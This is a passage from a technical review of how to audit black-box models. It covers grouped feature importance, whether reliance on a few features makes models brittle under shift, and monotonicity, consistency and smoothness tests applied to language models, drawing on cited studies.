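A better remedy for concentration is to treat correlated features as a group. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting the group's total importance, which is more stable than its members' shares. With permutation importance, the tester can shuffle the group's columns together, so that each case's values for those features stay together. This avoids impossible combinations within the group, but not between the group and other features. The tester can also measure importance by refitting the model without the group, a method that *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) calls leave-one-group-out importance.

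Grouping is also necessary when one feature takes up many columns. Many models take a category as a set of yes-or-no columns, and in the census data that Patel used, occupation would need 15. If occupation has 30% of the total attribution, spread evenly across those columns, each column has 2%, and income, with 20%, looks like the top feature.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, add up the contributions of a categorical feature's columns to get its total effect. The contributions need to keep their signs until they are added. If two columns contribute +0.10 and −0.08 to a prediction, the feature's total effect is 0.02, but adding the absolute values gives 0.18.

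There is no neutral way to choose the groups. A low correlation threshold may merge income, debt and occupation into one group with nearly all the attribution, while a high one leaves nearly identical features in separate groups. It seems sensible to state the threshold and report the shares both with and without grouping.

Recoding a feature can change the shares too. Hwang and colleagues kept a model fixed but grouped ages into 12 ranges and replaced each person's age with the typical age in their range. For one person, age's SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. Merging White and Asian people, or White and Black people, into one category brought the importance of race close to zero in some cases. A lender could use such choices to hide how much a model relies on a protected feature.

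Patel ran a similar test on 120 people, with age grouped into 3, 5 or 10 ranges. Age's SHAP value changed in all six set-ups by more than random sampling could explain, but the order of the features barely changed (median rank correlation above 0.979). Hwang and colleagues often saw age drop three to five places when it had ranked first, so the size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the data. Patel also shows that, for Kernel SHAP, this recoding is equivalent to explaining the same model for a person of a slightly different age, with the background ages changed in the same way. Some of the change in SHAP value therefore comes from a real difference in the model's input.

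### Averages over cases

Even with sensible groups, an average over all cases can hide predictions that rest on a single input. Suppose a linear model has ten equally weighted warning flags, such as a past bankruptcy or a fraud alert. Each flag applies to 1% of applicants, and nobody has more than one. The average absolute SHAP value is the same for every flag, so each has a 10% share, and the model appears to rely on all ten equally. But for an applicant with a flag, that flag's SHAP value is 0.99 times the weight and each of the other nine is −0.01 times the weight, so the one flag accounts for 92% of the total absolute attribution.

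Melis and colleagues compute evenness separately for each case and then average the results. This is better, but the average can still hide a minority of cases. In the flag example, 90% of applicants have no flag and a top-1 share of 10%, so the average top-1 share is only 18%. A tester would learn more from the share of cases in which one feature has over half of the attribution. Here that is 10% of applicants, including everyone the flags affect.

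A median can hide even more of a model's reliance on a feature. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2026) replaces a feature with a typical value, records how much the loss rises for each case, and tests whether the median rise is above zero. The test gives exact p-values without retraining the model, which helps in deciding whether a small share is more than noise. But if a model uses a feature only for the self-employed, and they make up a third of applicants, the median is zero and the test finds no evidence that the feature matters. Running the test separately on the self-employed could reveal the reliance.

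## Whether reliance on a few features makes a model brittle

Suppose a lender's model bases most of its score on a credit bureau's rating. If the bureau's feed fails and the software fills in the same default value for everyone, the model loses most of the information it used to tell applicants apart. A model that spread its reliance over 20 inputs would lose much less if one of them failed.

The general argument for brittleness has three premises: a model's output depends mostly on a few features, those features may fail in use, and the other features can't compensate. If all three hold, the model is brittle, meaning it tends to fail or change its decisions when a few inputs go missing, shift or are altered. Concentration measures test only the first premise.

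### Deleting features

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) made the argument precise. Their examples were spam filters whose most informative words go out of date and cameras whose pixels die. They represented a lost feature by setting its value to zero, and they assumed the worst case, in which an opponent deletes the K features whose loss does the most damage on each input.

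Their classifier adds up contributions wⱼxⱼ (weight times feature value) and decides by the sign of the total. If y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, the margin y Σ wⱼxⱼ is positive when the classifier is right. The opponent's best move is to delete the K features that contribute most to the right answer:

worst-case margin = y Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ − (sum of the K largest values of y wⱼxⱼ)

Globerson and Roweis trained a classifier on this quantity instead of the ordinary margin. They tested it on simulated data with 20 features, where the first had a true weight of 5 and the others −2 each. As they deleted the first feature from more of the test cases, a standard linear classifier made more errors, while their classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant. The simulation guarantees the first two premises, though, since the deleted feature is also the most important one.

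The formula also shows that whether the other features can compensate for losing the top one depends on their signs and on how far the score is from the cut-off. Absolute attribution shares include neither. Suppose three features contribute 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 to the right answer. The margin is 1.1, and deleting the largest contribution leaves 0.5, so the decision stands. If the third feature contributes −0.3 instead, the margin is 0.5 and the same deletion leaves −0.1, so the decision flips. The top feature has 55% of the absolute attribution in both cases.

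Some training methods concentrate weight on fewer features than others. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) considers a diagnostic model trained on patients who had every test but used on patients who did not. The usual penalty on squared weights still lets a classifier put most of its weight on one very informative test. A penalty on absolute weights favours even fewer features, which makes the classifier more vulnerable when features are missing. Dekel and Shamir instead cap the largest weight, which forces the classifier to rely on more features.

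Both papers train a model to withstand a type of failure chosen in advance. A tester of a finished black-box model usually doesn't know what will fail, and wants to find out whether reliance on a few features can predict failures.

### Prediction sets during the COVID-19 shift

Lee tested this on models that output prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of labels that should contain the correct one in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set actually contains the correct label. The method scores each label by adding up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to that one. If the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the scores are 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.00. The method then uses a separate sample of cases to find a cut-off, chosen so that 90% of correct labels score at or below it. With a cut-off of 0.90, the set in this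 example contains the first two labels, because their scores are below the cut-off. The 90% guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as that sample.

The eight tasks involved predicting details of supply-chain orders, such as payment terms. Lee trained boosted trees with LightGBM on orders from before February 2020, used orders from February to July to set the cut-offs, and tested the models on later orders. The table gives averages over 50 training runs.

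| Predicted detail | Number of labels | Top feature's SHAP share | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 48.8% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 23.7% | 8.5 |

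The rank correlation between the last two columns is 0.833 (p = 0.010). Standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results barely correlated with the coverage lost (at most 0.19). If Lee's result holds up, a lender could get information from concentration that ordinary monitoring doesn't provide, and get it before the model goes into use.

The second premise seems to matter too. For shipping condition and sales group, the main feature was the sales document number, and only 2% of its distinct values occurred in both the training and the test data. A developer could see without computing any attributions that this is a bad feature to rely on. But new document numbers can't be the whole explanation, because when Lee repeated the exercise with data from 2018 and 2019, the numbers were presumably just as new, yet no task lost more than 2 points.

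The sales-office model is the clear exception, with a top share of 42.6% and almost no loss. Lee attributes the small loss to a stable feature, the sales organisation, 61% of whose values occurred in both periods. But another table in the paper shows no overlap between the two periods' values. The paper is also inconsistent about whether this was the model's top feature or a secondary one. If it was the top feature, the second premise failed, and if it was secondary, the third did. A simpler explanation is that the task was easy. Coverage was 99.9% before the shift, and all the other types of model Lee tried on this task also lost 0.1 points or less.

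### How much the correlation shows

With only eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.30 to 1.00. Lee also tried other measures of concentration, which gave correlations of 0.619 (Herfindahl index), 0.571 (entropy), 0.524 (top-2 share) and 0.500 (Gini coefficient). None of these was statistically significant. Lee concludes that dependence on a single feature is what matters.

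That conclusion depends largely on the sales-office task, where the top two features had 77.0% of the attribution. Without that task, the top-2 correlation rises from 0.524 to 0.82, and the top-1 correlation rises to 0.96. The top-1 share still does better, but the data are weak evidence about which measure is best. Correcting for testing five measures also raises the p-value for the top-1 share to 0.050.

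The number of labels is a possible confounder, because tasks with more labels tended to lose more coverage (correlation 0.743). When Lee controlled for the number of labels, the correlation with concentration fell to 0.629 and was no longer significant.

Lee then added eight datasets from other fields. Over all 16 tasks, the correlation with concentration was 0.853, or 0.771 after controlling for the number of labels. But four of the eight new datasets had no real shift between training and test cases, because both came from random or predefined splits of the same data. Models for these datasets would probably have kept their coverage however concentrated the models were. All four happened to have low concentration, so they strengthen the correlation without testing the argument.

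Only one of the four datasets with a real shift had a concentrated model. That model, which classifies forest by tree type, had a top share of 49.8% and lost 81.8 points. Lee describes the training areas as spruce, fir and lodgepole pine, and the test area as cottonwood and willow. The model may have failed because it had seen few or no examples of the test area's tree types. A model of network attacks had a top share of 21.1% but lost 15.9 points on average, with large differences between runs. The other two models had low concentration and kept most of their coverage.

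Lee left out a ninth dataset, which had a top share of 48.9% and no loss, because it had only three labels and the method behaves differently with so few. The exclusion is defensible, but including the dataset lowers the correlation to 0.654.

It is also unclear whether the supply-chain models' predictions got worse. On all three tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage, accuracy rose after the shift, by 11.9 points for shipping condition. The scoring rule may explain why coverage fell anyway. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.97, that label's score is also 0.97, which is above a cut-off of 0.90, so the prediction set excludes it. A model that becomes more confident can therefore lose coverage while making fewer errors. Lee did find that predictions on these three tasks became more confident, but interpreted this as confident error.

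Some versions of the method always keep the most likely label, which means accuracy can't exceed coverage. Coverage for shipping condition was 21.8% after the shift. If the experiment used one of these versions, the model was right at most 22% of the time after the shift and 10% before it, assuming the two figures come from comparable runs. Its results would then be little evidence about the models people rely on, because it was so weak.

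### What the theorem assumes

Lee also proves that coverage can get worse as concentration increases, on three assumptions. One is that the model's probabilities are a weighted average of two parts:

p(y | x) = C · g(y | x₁) + (1 − C) · h(y | the other features)

Here C is the concentration on the top feature, x₁. The remaining two assumptions are that, after the shift, g gives the correct label almost no probability and h works exactly as well as before. If h gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 and g gives it zero, a model with C = 0.25 gives it 0.45, and one with C = 0.50 gives it 0.30. Lee shows that, under these assumptions, an upper limit on coverage falls or stays the same as C rises.

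These assumptions closely match the premises of the brittleness argument, so the theorem shows that the conclusion follows from those premises, but not that real models satisfy them. A tree ensemble doesn't have to combine its features in fixed proportions. Lee also describes the first assumption as an idealisation, because the SHAP values divide up log-odds rather than probabilities.

### The same tasks with other types of model

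Lee repeated the eight supply-chain tasks with four other types of model.

| Type of model | Correlation between top share and coverage lost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosting) | 0.833 | 0.010 |
| CatBoost (boosting) | 0.667 | 0.071 |
| XGBoost (boosting) | 0.548 | 0.16 |
| Neural network | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Random forest (bagging) | 0.30 | 0.47 |

All the correlations are positive, but only the first is significant. The neural network's shares come from permutation importance instead of SHAP, so they aren't strictly comparable.

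Individual tasks show larger discrepancies. On shipping condition, CatBoost had a slightly higher top share than LightGBM, at 53.7%, but lost only 1.1 points, while LightGBM lost 71.6. On sales group and payment terms, the neural network relied on its features fairly evenly, with top shares of about 28%, but still lost 78.4 and 60.6 points. A low top share therefore doesn't rule out brittleness, at least for neural networks.

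LightGBM's losses also varied between training runs, although its top share barely changed, so concentration can't explain why some runs failed and others didn't. On shipping point, the average loss was 18.5 points and the median was 1.2, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. This variation makes the figures for the other tree ensembles less reliable, because each comes from a single run.

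Lee argues that boosting creates real dependence on one feature, while bagging averages it away. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, offer some theoretical support. They define feature instability as

FI = (1/d) Σⱼ E[ (f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x))² ]

where f₋ⱼ is the model retrained without feature j. They prove that choosing from a random subset of features at each split, as random forests do, gives better guarantees of a low FI, and that smaller subsets give stronger ones. But FI assumes retraining, and a lender whose data feed fails this morning has to use the model as it is.

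### Evenness in malware detectors

Melis and colleagues studied five detectors of malicious Android apps. For each app, they measured how evenly the detector's attributions were spread over the app's features, and how robust its classification was to changes in a limited number of features. The table gives the rank correlations between evenness and robustness. It uses the evenness measure based on the Gini coefficient and attributions from Integrated Gradients.

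| Detector | Apps from 2010–2012 | Apps from 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| The same, with capped weights | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Nonlinear support vector machine | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Every correlation is positive, which fits the argument, but four of the five are much weaker for the newer apps. With the other evenness measure, which depends only on the largest share, ridge regression's correlation for the newer apps is 0.08.

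The attribution method also matters. When Melis and colleagues used the plain slope of the output as the attribution, the nonlinear detector's correlation was 0.41 for the older apps and −0.64 for the newer ones. The linear detectors have the same slope for every app, so their correlation is undefined.

These correlations compare apps within one detector, so they help identify which verdicts are fragile but do not directly indicate which detector to choose. They may also arise partly from how far each app's score is from the cut-off. An app with many suspicious features will tend to have both a more even attribution and a score further from the cut-off, and that distance alone would make the verdict harder to change.

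### Damaging the inputs directly

A tester can also skip attribution and measure what happens when inputs fail. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) proposes a procedure that needs only queries to the model. It groups the columns that come from the same original field, replaces one group at a time with typical values from the training data, and ranks the groups by how much each replacement reduces the model's margin (the gap between its two highest class scores). It then removes the groups cumulatively in that order.

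The resulting score combines the average share of the margin lost along the way, the number k of groups removed before the decision first flips, and the severity s of partial damage at which it first flips:

score = 1 − exp(−u), where u = ⅓ · (average margin loss) + ⅓ · (1/k) + ⅓ · (average of 1/s)

If a decision never flips under some type of partial damage, that type adds nothing to the last term. Removing groups in a fixed order can miss a smaller set that would also flip the decision. In the 2,048 cases where Cenacchi and colleagues could check every set, the fixed order gave the smallest number of groups 87% of the time.

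They tested the score on seven datasets and nine types of model. They called a confident prediction brittle if it had a probability of at least 0.90 but flipped or lost half its margin when they randomly masked inputs, dropped them or added noise to them. The score identified these cases with an AUC of 0.915, while the model's own confidence (0.434) and the best related measure (0.510) were no better than guessing. A reviewer who checked the 20% of cases with the highest scores would find 88.9% of the brittle ones.

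The score and the labels both come from damaging inputs, although in different ways. A high AUC therefore shows that one stress test predicts another, which is easier than predicting failures in use. The labels also don't depend on the true outcomes, so a case counts as brittle even if noise flips a wrong prediction to a right one.

Cenacchi and colleagues tried a more realistic test with fields that were actually missing or marked unknown in the raw data, and the AUC fell to between 0.812 and 0.827. Even in this test, they measured the damage by replacing those fields with the same typical values that the score uses. A simpler score based on grouped SHAP values reached a moderate AUC of 0.682 to 0.696, which is the most direct estimate here of how well attribution identifies individual brittle predictions.

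Their results also cast doubt on the idea that averaging trees protects a model. On average over the seven datasets, random forests lost 0.44 of the original margin along the removal path and extra trees, a similar averaging method, lost 0.52, while the three boosting programs lost between 0.38 and 0.40. Lee's random forests may therefore have been less vulnerable to one particular shift without being more robust in general.

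In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed features from 12 datasets after training, filled the gaps with the average or most common value, and measured the models' accuracy. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the importance of the missing features. With 40% of features removed, accuracy on yes-or-no tasks fell by about 19% for LightGBM, 11% for CatBoost and 6% for a simple neural network.

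This confirms that losing informative features hurts performance. But Cheng and colleagues ranked the features by a simple correlation in the dataset, not by how much each model relied on them. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a model that relies on a few features does worse than one that relies on its features more evenly, given the same data.

### When concentration makes a model more robust

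Other research seems to contradict the argument. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on inputs in which an opponent could change every feature by a small amount. This training is meant to make networks more robust, and it also made their attributions more concentrated, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. They proved the effect for one-layer networks and observed it in deep ones.

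The two sides are describing different failures, as two linear models illustrate. A narrow model uses one feature with a signal of 1, and a broad model uses ten features with a signal of 0.1 each. All weights are 1, so both models give a score of 1.

| What goes wrong | Change in the narrow model's score | Change in the broad model's score |
|---|---|---|
| One feature is lost | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Every feature shifts by 0.1 in the harmful direction | 0.1 | 1.0 |
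| Every feature gets an independent random error of typical size 0.1 | about 0.10 | about 0.32 |

Losing one feature removes the narrow model's whole score and a tenth of the broad model's. A small shift in every feature affects the broad model more, because its ten small errors add up. This is true even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out.

The general rule uses dual norms, which are matched ways of measuring the size of a change in the inputs and the size of the weights. For a linear model,

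- if every feature can move by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε · Σ|wⱼ|;
- if the movements of all the features add up to at most ε, the score can change by at most ε · max|wⱼ|.

To protect a model against small changes to all its features, a developer has to keep the sum of the absolute weights small, which favours using few features. A large change to one feature is a different problem, because the developer then has to keep the largest weight small, which favours using many features. Dekel and Shamir protect against this second kind of change by capping the largest weight.

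Adversarial training of the kind that Chalasani and colleagues studied subtracts ε · Σ|wⱼ| from the margin of a linear model. If ε is 0.1, a feature with a signal of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the margin per unit of weight and loses 0.1 to the penalty, so it provides no net gain. A feature with a signal of 1 still adds 0.9. Training therefore drops the weak features, which concentrates the attributions on the strong ones.

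To apply the second limit to deletion, the tester needs to put the features on a common scale. In the example, the largest weight is 1 in both models, but losing a feature can change the score only by that feature's contribution. If the tester measures each feature in units of its own signal, the largest weights become 1 and 0.1, and losing a feature moves it by one unit. The second limit then correctly gives 1 and 0.1.

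The rule is exact only for linear models. It holds approximately for a neural network when the changes are small, but not for a tree ensemble, whose output changes in jumps. The rule may still explain why Lee's neural networks could fail without relying on any single feature. By Lee's count, half of the features in the order-level tasks and six of the seven in the item-level tasks had shifted, and a model that uses many features is exposed to all of those shifts. Lee suggests something similar but didn't test it.

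Features can also fail together. If all ten inputs of the broad model come from the same credit bureau, an outage removes all of them, so spreading the weight across them gives no protection. A lender who worries about outages should therefore group features by supplier before computing shares. Inflation moves incomes, debts and loan amounts together, and it may do more harm to a model that uses all of them than to one that uses fewer.

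Simulating the likely failures directly seems best. For 20 features and 1,000 applicants, replacing each feature in turn takes 21,000 queries, including one for each unchanged application. The tester can then count how many decisions flip and, if the outcomes are known, measure how much accuracy falls. Each further test, such as replacing all of a supplier's features together or raising all the money amounts by 5%, takes another 1,000 queries. The replacement values should match what the lender's software would fill in, because an average income and a zero can have very different effects. For the constrained bladder-cancer model, which relied mainly on four of its 18 features, a natural first test is to blank out the rate of earlier recurrences, since a new clinic may not have that history.

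## Applying the tests to language models and other opaque predictors

The lender's model takes a row of numbers and returns a number. Other black boxes take a page of text, a photograph or a long series of readings, and some give a different answer each time they run on the same input. To test monotonicity, a tester needs an ordered input that can be changed while the others stay fixed, and has to know whether the output should rise or fall as that input increases. To test smoothness, the tester needs a meaningful unit of distance between inputs. Every test is much easier if the same input always gives the same output.

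| Condition | Language model | Image model | Model of a series of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered input that can change alone | numbers in the text, but not most words | brightness of a pixel, though one pixel rarely matters | one reading, though its neighbours usually move with it |
| Unit of distance | for numbers, but not for words | for brightness, but not for what the picture shows | for the size of a reading |
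| Repeatable output | often not | usually | usually |
| Known direction | for some quantities | hardly ever for a pixel | for some quantities |

### Varying one number in a prompt

Suppose the lender gives a language model a written application and asks for an approval score between 0 and 1. The tester can turn the application into a template, change only the income and run the model at each income on the grid. This gives an ICE curve, with the rest of the text serving as the other features, which are held fixed. Income still has an order, a unit and an expected direction of effect on the score.

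A tester can change the income in an application alone only if the rest of the text is consistent with the new value. An application that states an income of 80,000 dollars and also mentions years of living on the minimum wage contradicts itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of their own behaviour, shows that such contradictions arise when an edit changes one concept but leaves related ones unchanged. They are the written equivalent of the impossible applicants discussed earlier, and the tester has to read the template to find them.

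Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, for monotonicity. They gave it descriptions of 1,560 real suspects, along with ten variants of each with a better or worse criminal record, and asked whether each should get bail. For 78 suspects (5%), the model's answer was no with one record and yes with a worse one. The only possible answers were yes, no or undecided, so the test could have missed smaller reversals.

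### Separating a reversal from noise

Language models usually pick each piece of their output at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different scores. The temperature setting controls this randomness. Setting it to zero reduces this variation, but repeated runs can still differ slightly (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025, *Robustness is Important*).

The lender's requirement therefore needs rewording. If F(v, r) is the random score at income v, a natural version compares averages over many runs:

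E[F(v, r)] ≤ E[F(v′, r)] whenever v ≤ v′

Suppose the tester runs the same application five times at each of two incomes.

| Income | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.612 |
| $50,000 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.558 |

The mean falls by 0.054. The tester can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this. If income had no effect, every way of splitting the ten scores between the two incomes, five to each, would be equally likely. Only two of the 252 possible splits give a fall of 0.054 or more, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, which is good evidence of a real reversal. A single run at each income would have been much weaker evidence, because the score would fall about half the time even if income had no effect.

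Testing many pairs makes false alarms more likely. Seven incomes make 21 pairs, so if income had no effect, a tester who used a 5% threshold for each pair would expect about one false reversal. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0024 for 21 pairs. With five runs per income, no pair can reach that threshold, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. With six runs it is 1/924, or 0.001. Given the spread in the table, detecting a fall as small as 0.01 four times out of five would take more than 80 runs per income, so finding nothing significant after five runs is little evidence that the model is monotonic.

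When the output is free text, there is no score to average. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare the answers to the original prompt with one another, then with the answers to the changed prompt, and compute a statistic T for how much the two sets of similarities differ. Then they shuffle all 2k answers B times and recompute T each time:

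p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large) / (1 + B)

The shuffling needs no further queries. A small p-value shows that the change affected the answers, but not in which direction, so this test alone can't reveal a violation of monotonicity.

A requirement about averages also doesn't protect individual applicants. If the lender runs the model only once per application, the higher earner of two otherwise identical applicants may get the lower score by chance. The lender could reduce this risk by averaging several runs for each real application too.

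### Changes that should make no difference

Even a language model with repeatable outputs can respond to features that a tabular model doesn't have, such as column names. Liu and colleagues tested this in data fitting, where a language model is given example rows and predicts the outcome for a new one. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten variables plus a little noise. They then either gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 10, 20 or 500 examples in its prompt or trained it further (fine-tuning) on 4,000.

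After fine-tuning, the language model had an average error of 0.12 on 1,000 test cases, compared with 0.08 for linear regression and 0.48 for a random forest. With ten examples in the prompt, its average error was 0.92, still lower than the 1.53 from always guessing the mean.

They then made five changes that should not matter: renaming the variables, reordering them, rounding values from 15 digits to 10, switching from sentences to a structured data format, and changing the order of the examples. The table shows how much each one changed the average error, in either direction, when the variables followed a bell curve.

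| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26.1% | 28.0% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Variable order | 3.5% | 0.1% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Number of digits | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Format | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Order of examples | 34.0% | 25.9% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

Renaming variables drawn from a skewed distribution changed the error by 82% in the ten-example setting. For a random forest, changing the variable order, the digits or the row order changed the error by at most 0.15% on average, no more than a new random seed did. For a conventional neural network, the figure was at most 0.01%. TabPFN, a model built specifically for tables, was in between, with changes of 0.2% to 3.0%.

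Liu and colleagues also ran each setting twice unchanged. In all but two settings, the irrelevant changes moved individual predictions significantly more than a rerun did, so randomness can't explain the results. Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order didn't reliably help, and with 500 examples it made the sensitivity worse.

The percentages may understate the problem, because many predictions can change while the average error stays the same. However, the two general models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, are small and now old. The study also didn't test monotonicity, although its simulated outcome rises with every variable and would have suited such a test. For the lender, the wording of the template is one of the "other features". A reversal found with one wording may disappear with another, so the tester should repeat the curve with several wordings.

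### Checking forecasts against one another

A tester can find a violation without knowing any correct answers, because a violation is a relation between two outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls the general method metamorphic testing. Engineers run a program on related inputs and check that the outputs are related as expected. The method is especially useful for forecasts, whose correct answers don't exist yet.

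Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to predict 50 quantities for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Each quantity can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest or the men's 100-metre record. They scored each set of five forecasts by

(1 − ρ)/2

where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the forecasts and the order they should have. They called a score above 0.2 a strong violation. GPT-3.5-turbo had one on 42% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16%. These are serious failures of order, since swapping two neighbouring years gives a score of only 0.05. But the score ignores the size of the changes, so a forecast that barely moves can fail because of trivial wobbles. In a similar check with reworded questions, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

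A later benchmark applies ten logical rules to yes-or-no forecasts. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) treat a model's probabilities as prices and compute the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against them. One of their rules is a monotonicity test: if event P can't happen without event Q, P must not get the higher probability. If the model gives P a probability a and Q a lower probability b, the guaranteed profit works out at

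−2 ln( √(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) )

A check fails if the profit is 0.01 or more. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give a profit of 0.0102 and just fail, while 0.50 and 0.42 give 0.0065 and pass. Probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 are only 0.04 apart, but they give 0.0158 and fail because the measure, like log-odds, gives more weight to reversals among rare events.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke this rule on 27% of question pairs from prediction markets and 18% of pairs based on news articles. Across the models tested, breaking the rule was correlated with less accurate forecasts, but not strongly (0.51 and 0.21). The correlation was much stronger for a rule about conditional probabilities (0.92 and 0.71). When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to follow some of the rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate.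 A model that answers 50% to every question would pass several of the checks. The benchmark includes 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028.

Newer models do better, though results differ. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested already handled nested events correctly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast. The training cut the model's average violation of the rule above from 0.010 to 0.003 but made it less consistent on some checks that compare an event with its opposite.

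*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search by asking it separately about events in nested chains, such as a candidate winning by at least 5% and by at least 1%. The average violation between neighbouring events was 0.0186, or about two percentage points. That average includes pairs in the right order, so it doesn't show how common violations were.

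Averaging ten runs per question cut this figure by 53%. If the disorder came only from independent, roughly bell-shaped noise around correctly ordered averages, ten runs should have cut it by at least 68%. So some of the disorder probably isn't noise, although occasional very large errors could also explain the smaller reduction.

Results may also depend on whether the tester asks related questions in separate chats or all in one, a distinction Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) make in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Consistency within one chat is a weaker requirement, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input. A lender who scores every application separately needs consistency across separate chats.

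Yuan and colleagues also show why a violation is easier to find than to repair. Suppose the model gives 0.40 for a win by at least 1% and 0.50 for a win by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts, which isotonic regression would also give, are 0.45 and 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this repair makes the first forecast wrong when it had been correct. The total squared error still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, and it never rises when the true probabilities are in order. In their data, this kind of repair removed every violation and improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. They also trained a second model to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them, which improved the score by 9.3% and removed 83% of the monotonicity violations.

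### Why the final layer doesn't guarantee order

Monotonicity is harder to build into a language model than into trees, where LightGBM can enforce it, because the quantity in question is only described in the text. A classifier based on a language model turns the text into a hidden state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Its final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each label and picks the label with the highest sum.

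Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer*, prove that such a layer can't guarantee monotonicity. A simplified version of their argument uses a hidden state with only two numbers: the proportion p that the text describes and a number z that reflects something else, such as its tone. Suppose the classifier chooses "most" over "few" when

4p + z − 2 > 0

A text with p = 0.3 and z = 1 gives 0.2, so the label is "most". A text with p = 0.7 and z = −1 has a higher proportion but gives −0.2, so the label is "few". Keeping the rest of the wording the same doesn't necessarily help, because changing a number in the text can also change z.

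The proof rules out a guarantee but doesn't show how often violations occur. In the paper's experiments, an ordinary fine-tuned classifier put 10.6% of test pairs in the wrong order. Two existing designs that treat the labels as an ordered scale still misordered 8.2% and 9.0%.

Zhang and Alanwar instead make the model estimate the proportion as a number, then choose the label whose centre on the scale is nearest. The label can never fall as the estimate rises. The estimate can still fall when the real proportion rises, so this design had a violation rate of 3.6% on 200 pairs of ordinary sentences, against 9.1% for the ordinary classifier. With expressions such as "the vast majority", it did hardly better than chance. A lender who used a similar design for income would get a score that is monotone in the model's estimate of income, but would still need queries to test whether the score is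 monotone in the income stated in the input.

### Smoothness after compression

Developers often compress language models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, found that this can make a model less smooth even when it barely affects accuracy. A language model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. They computed the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to each embedding x and averaged its size over the tokens:

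C = average of ‖∇ₓ f‖

For LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, C grew as compression reduced the number of bits from 4 to 3 to 2. At 3 bits the gradients had clearly increased although the prediction error had hardly changed, which is a good reason to repeat any smoothness test after compressing a model. Adding a term to preserve the gradients during 2-bit compression slightly raised average accuracy on nine tasks, by 0.4 to 0.6 points in three models.

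C may not be a dependable measure. It is an average, whereas a Lipschitz constant is a maximum, and a few tokens had far larger gradients than the rest. Xu and colleagues also compared a 16-bit model with one trained at about 1.6 bits. The gradients at the embeddings were nearly identical, and the difference appeared only inside the network, mostly in its early and middle layers. The measure therefore missed the loss of smoothness in this comparison, although it had detected it in another experiment.

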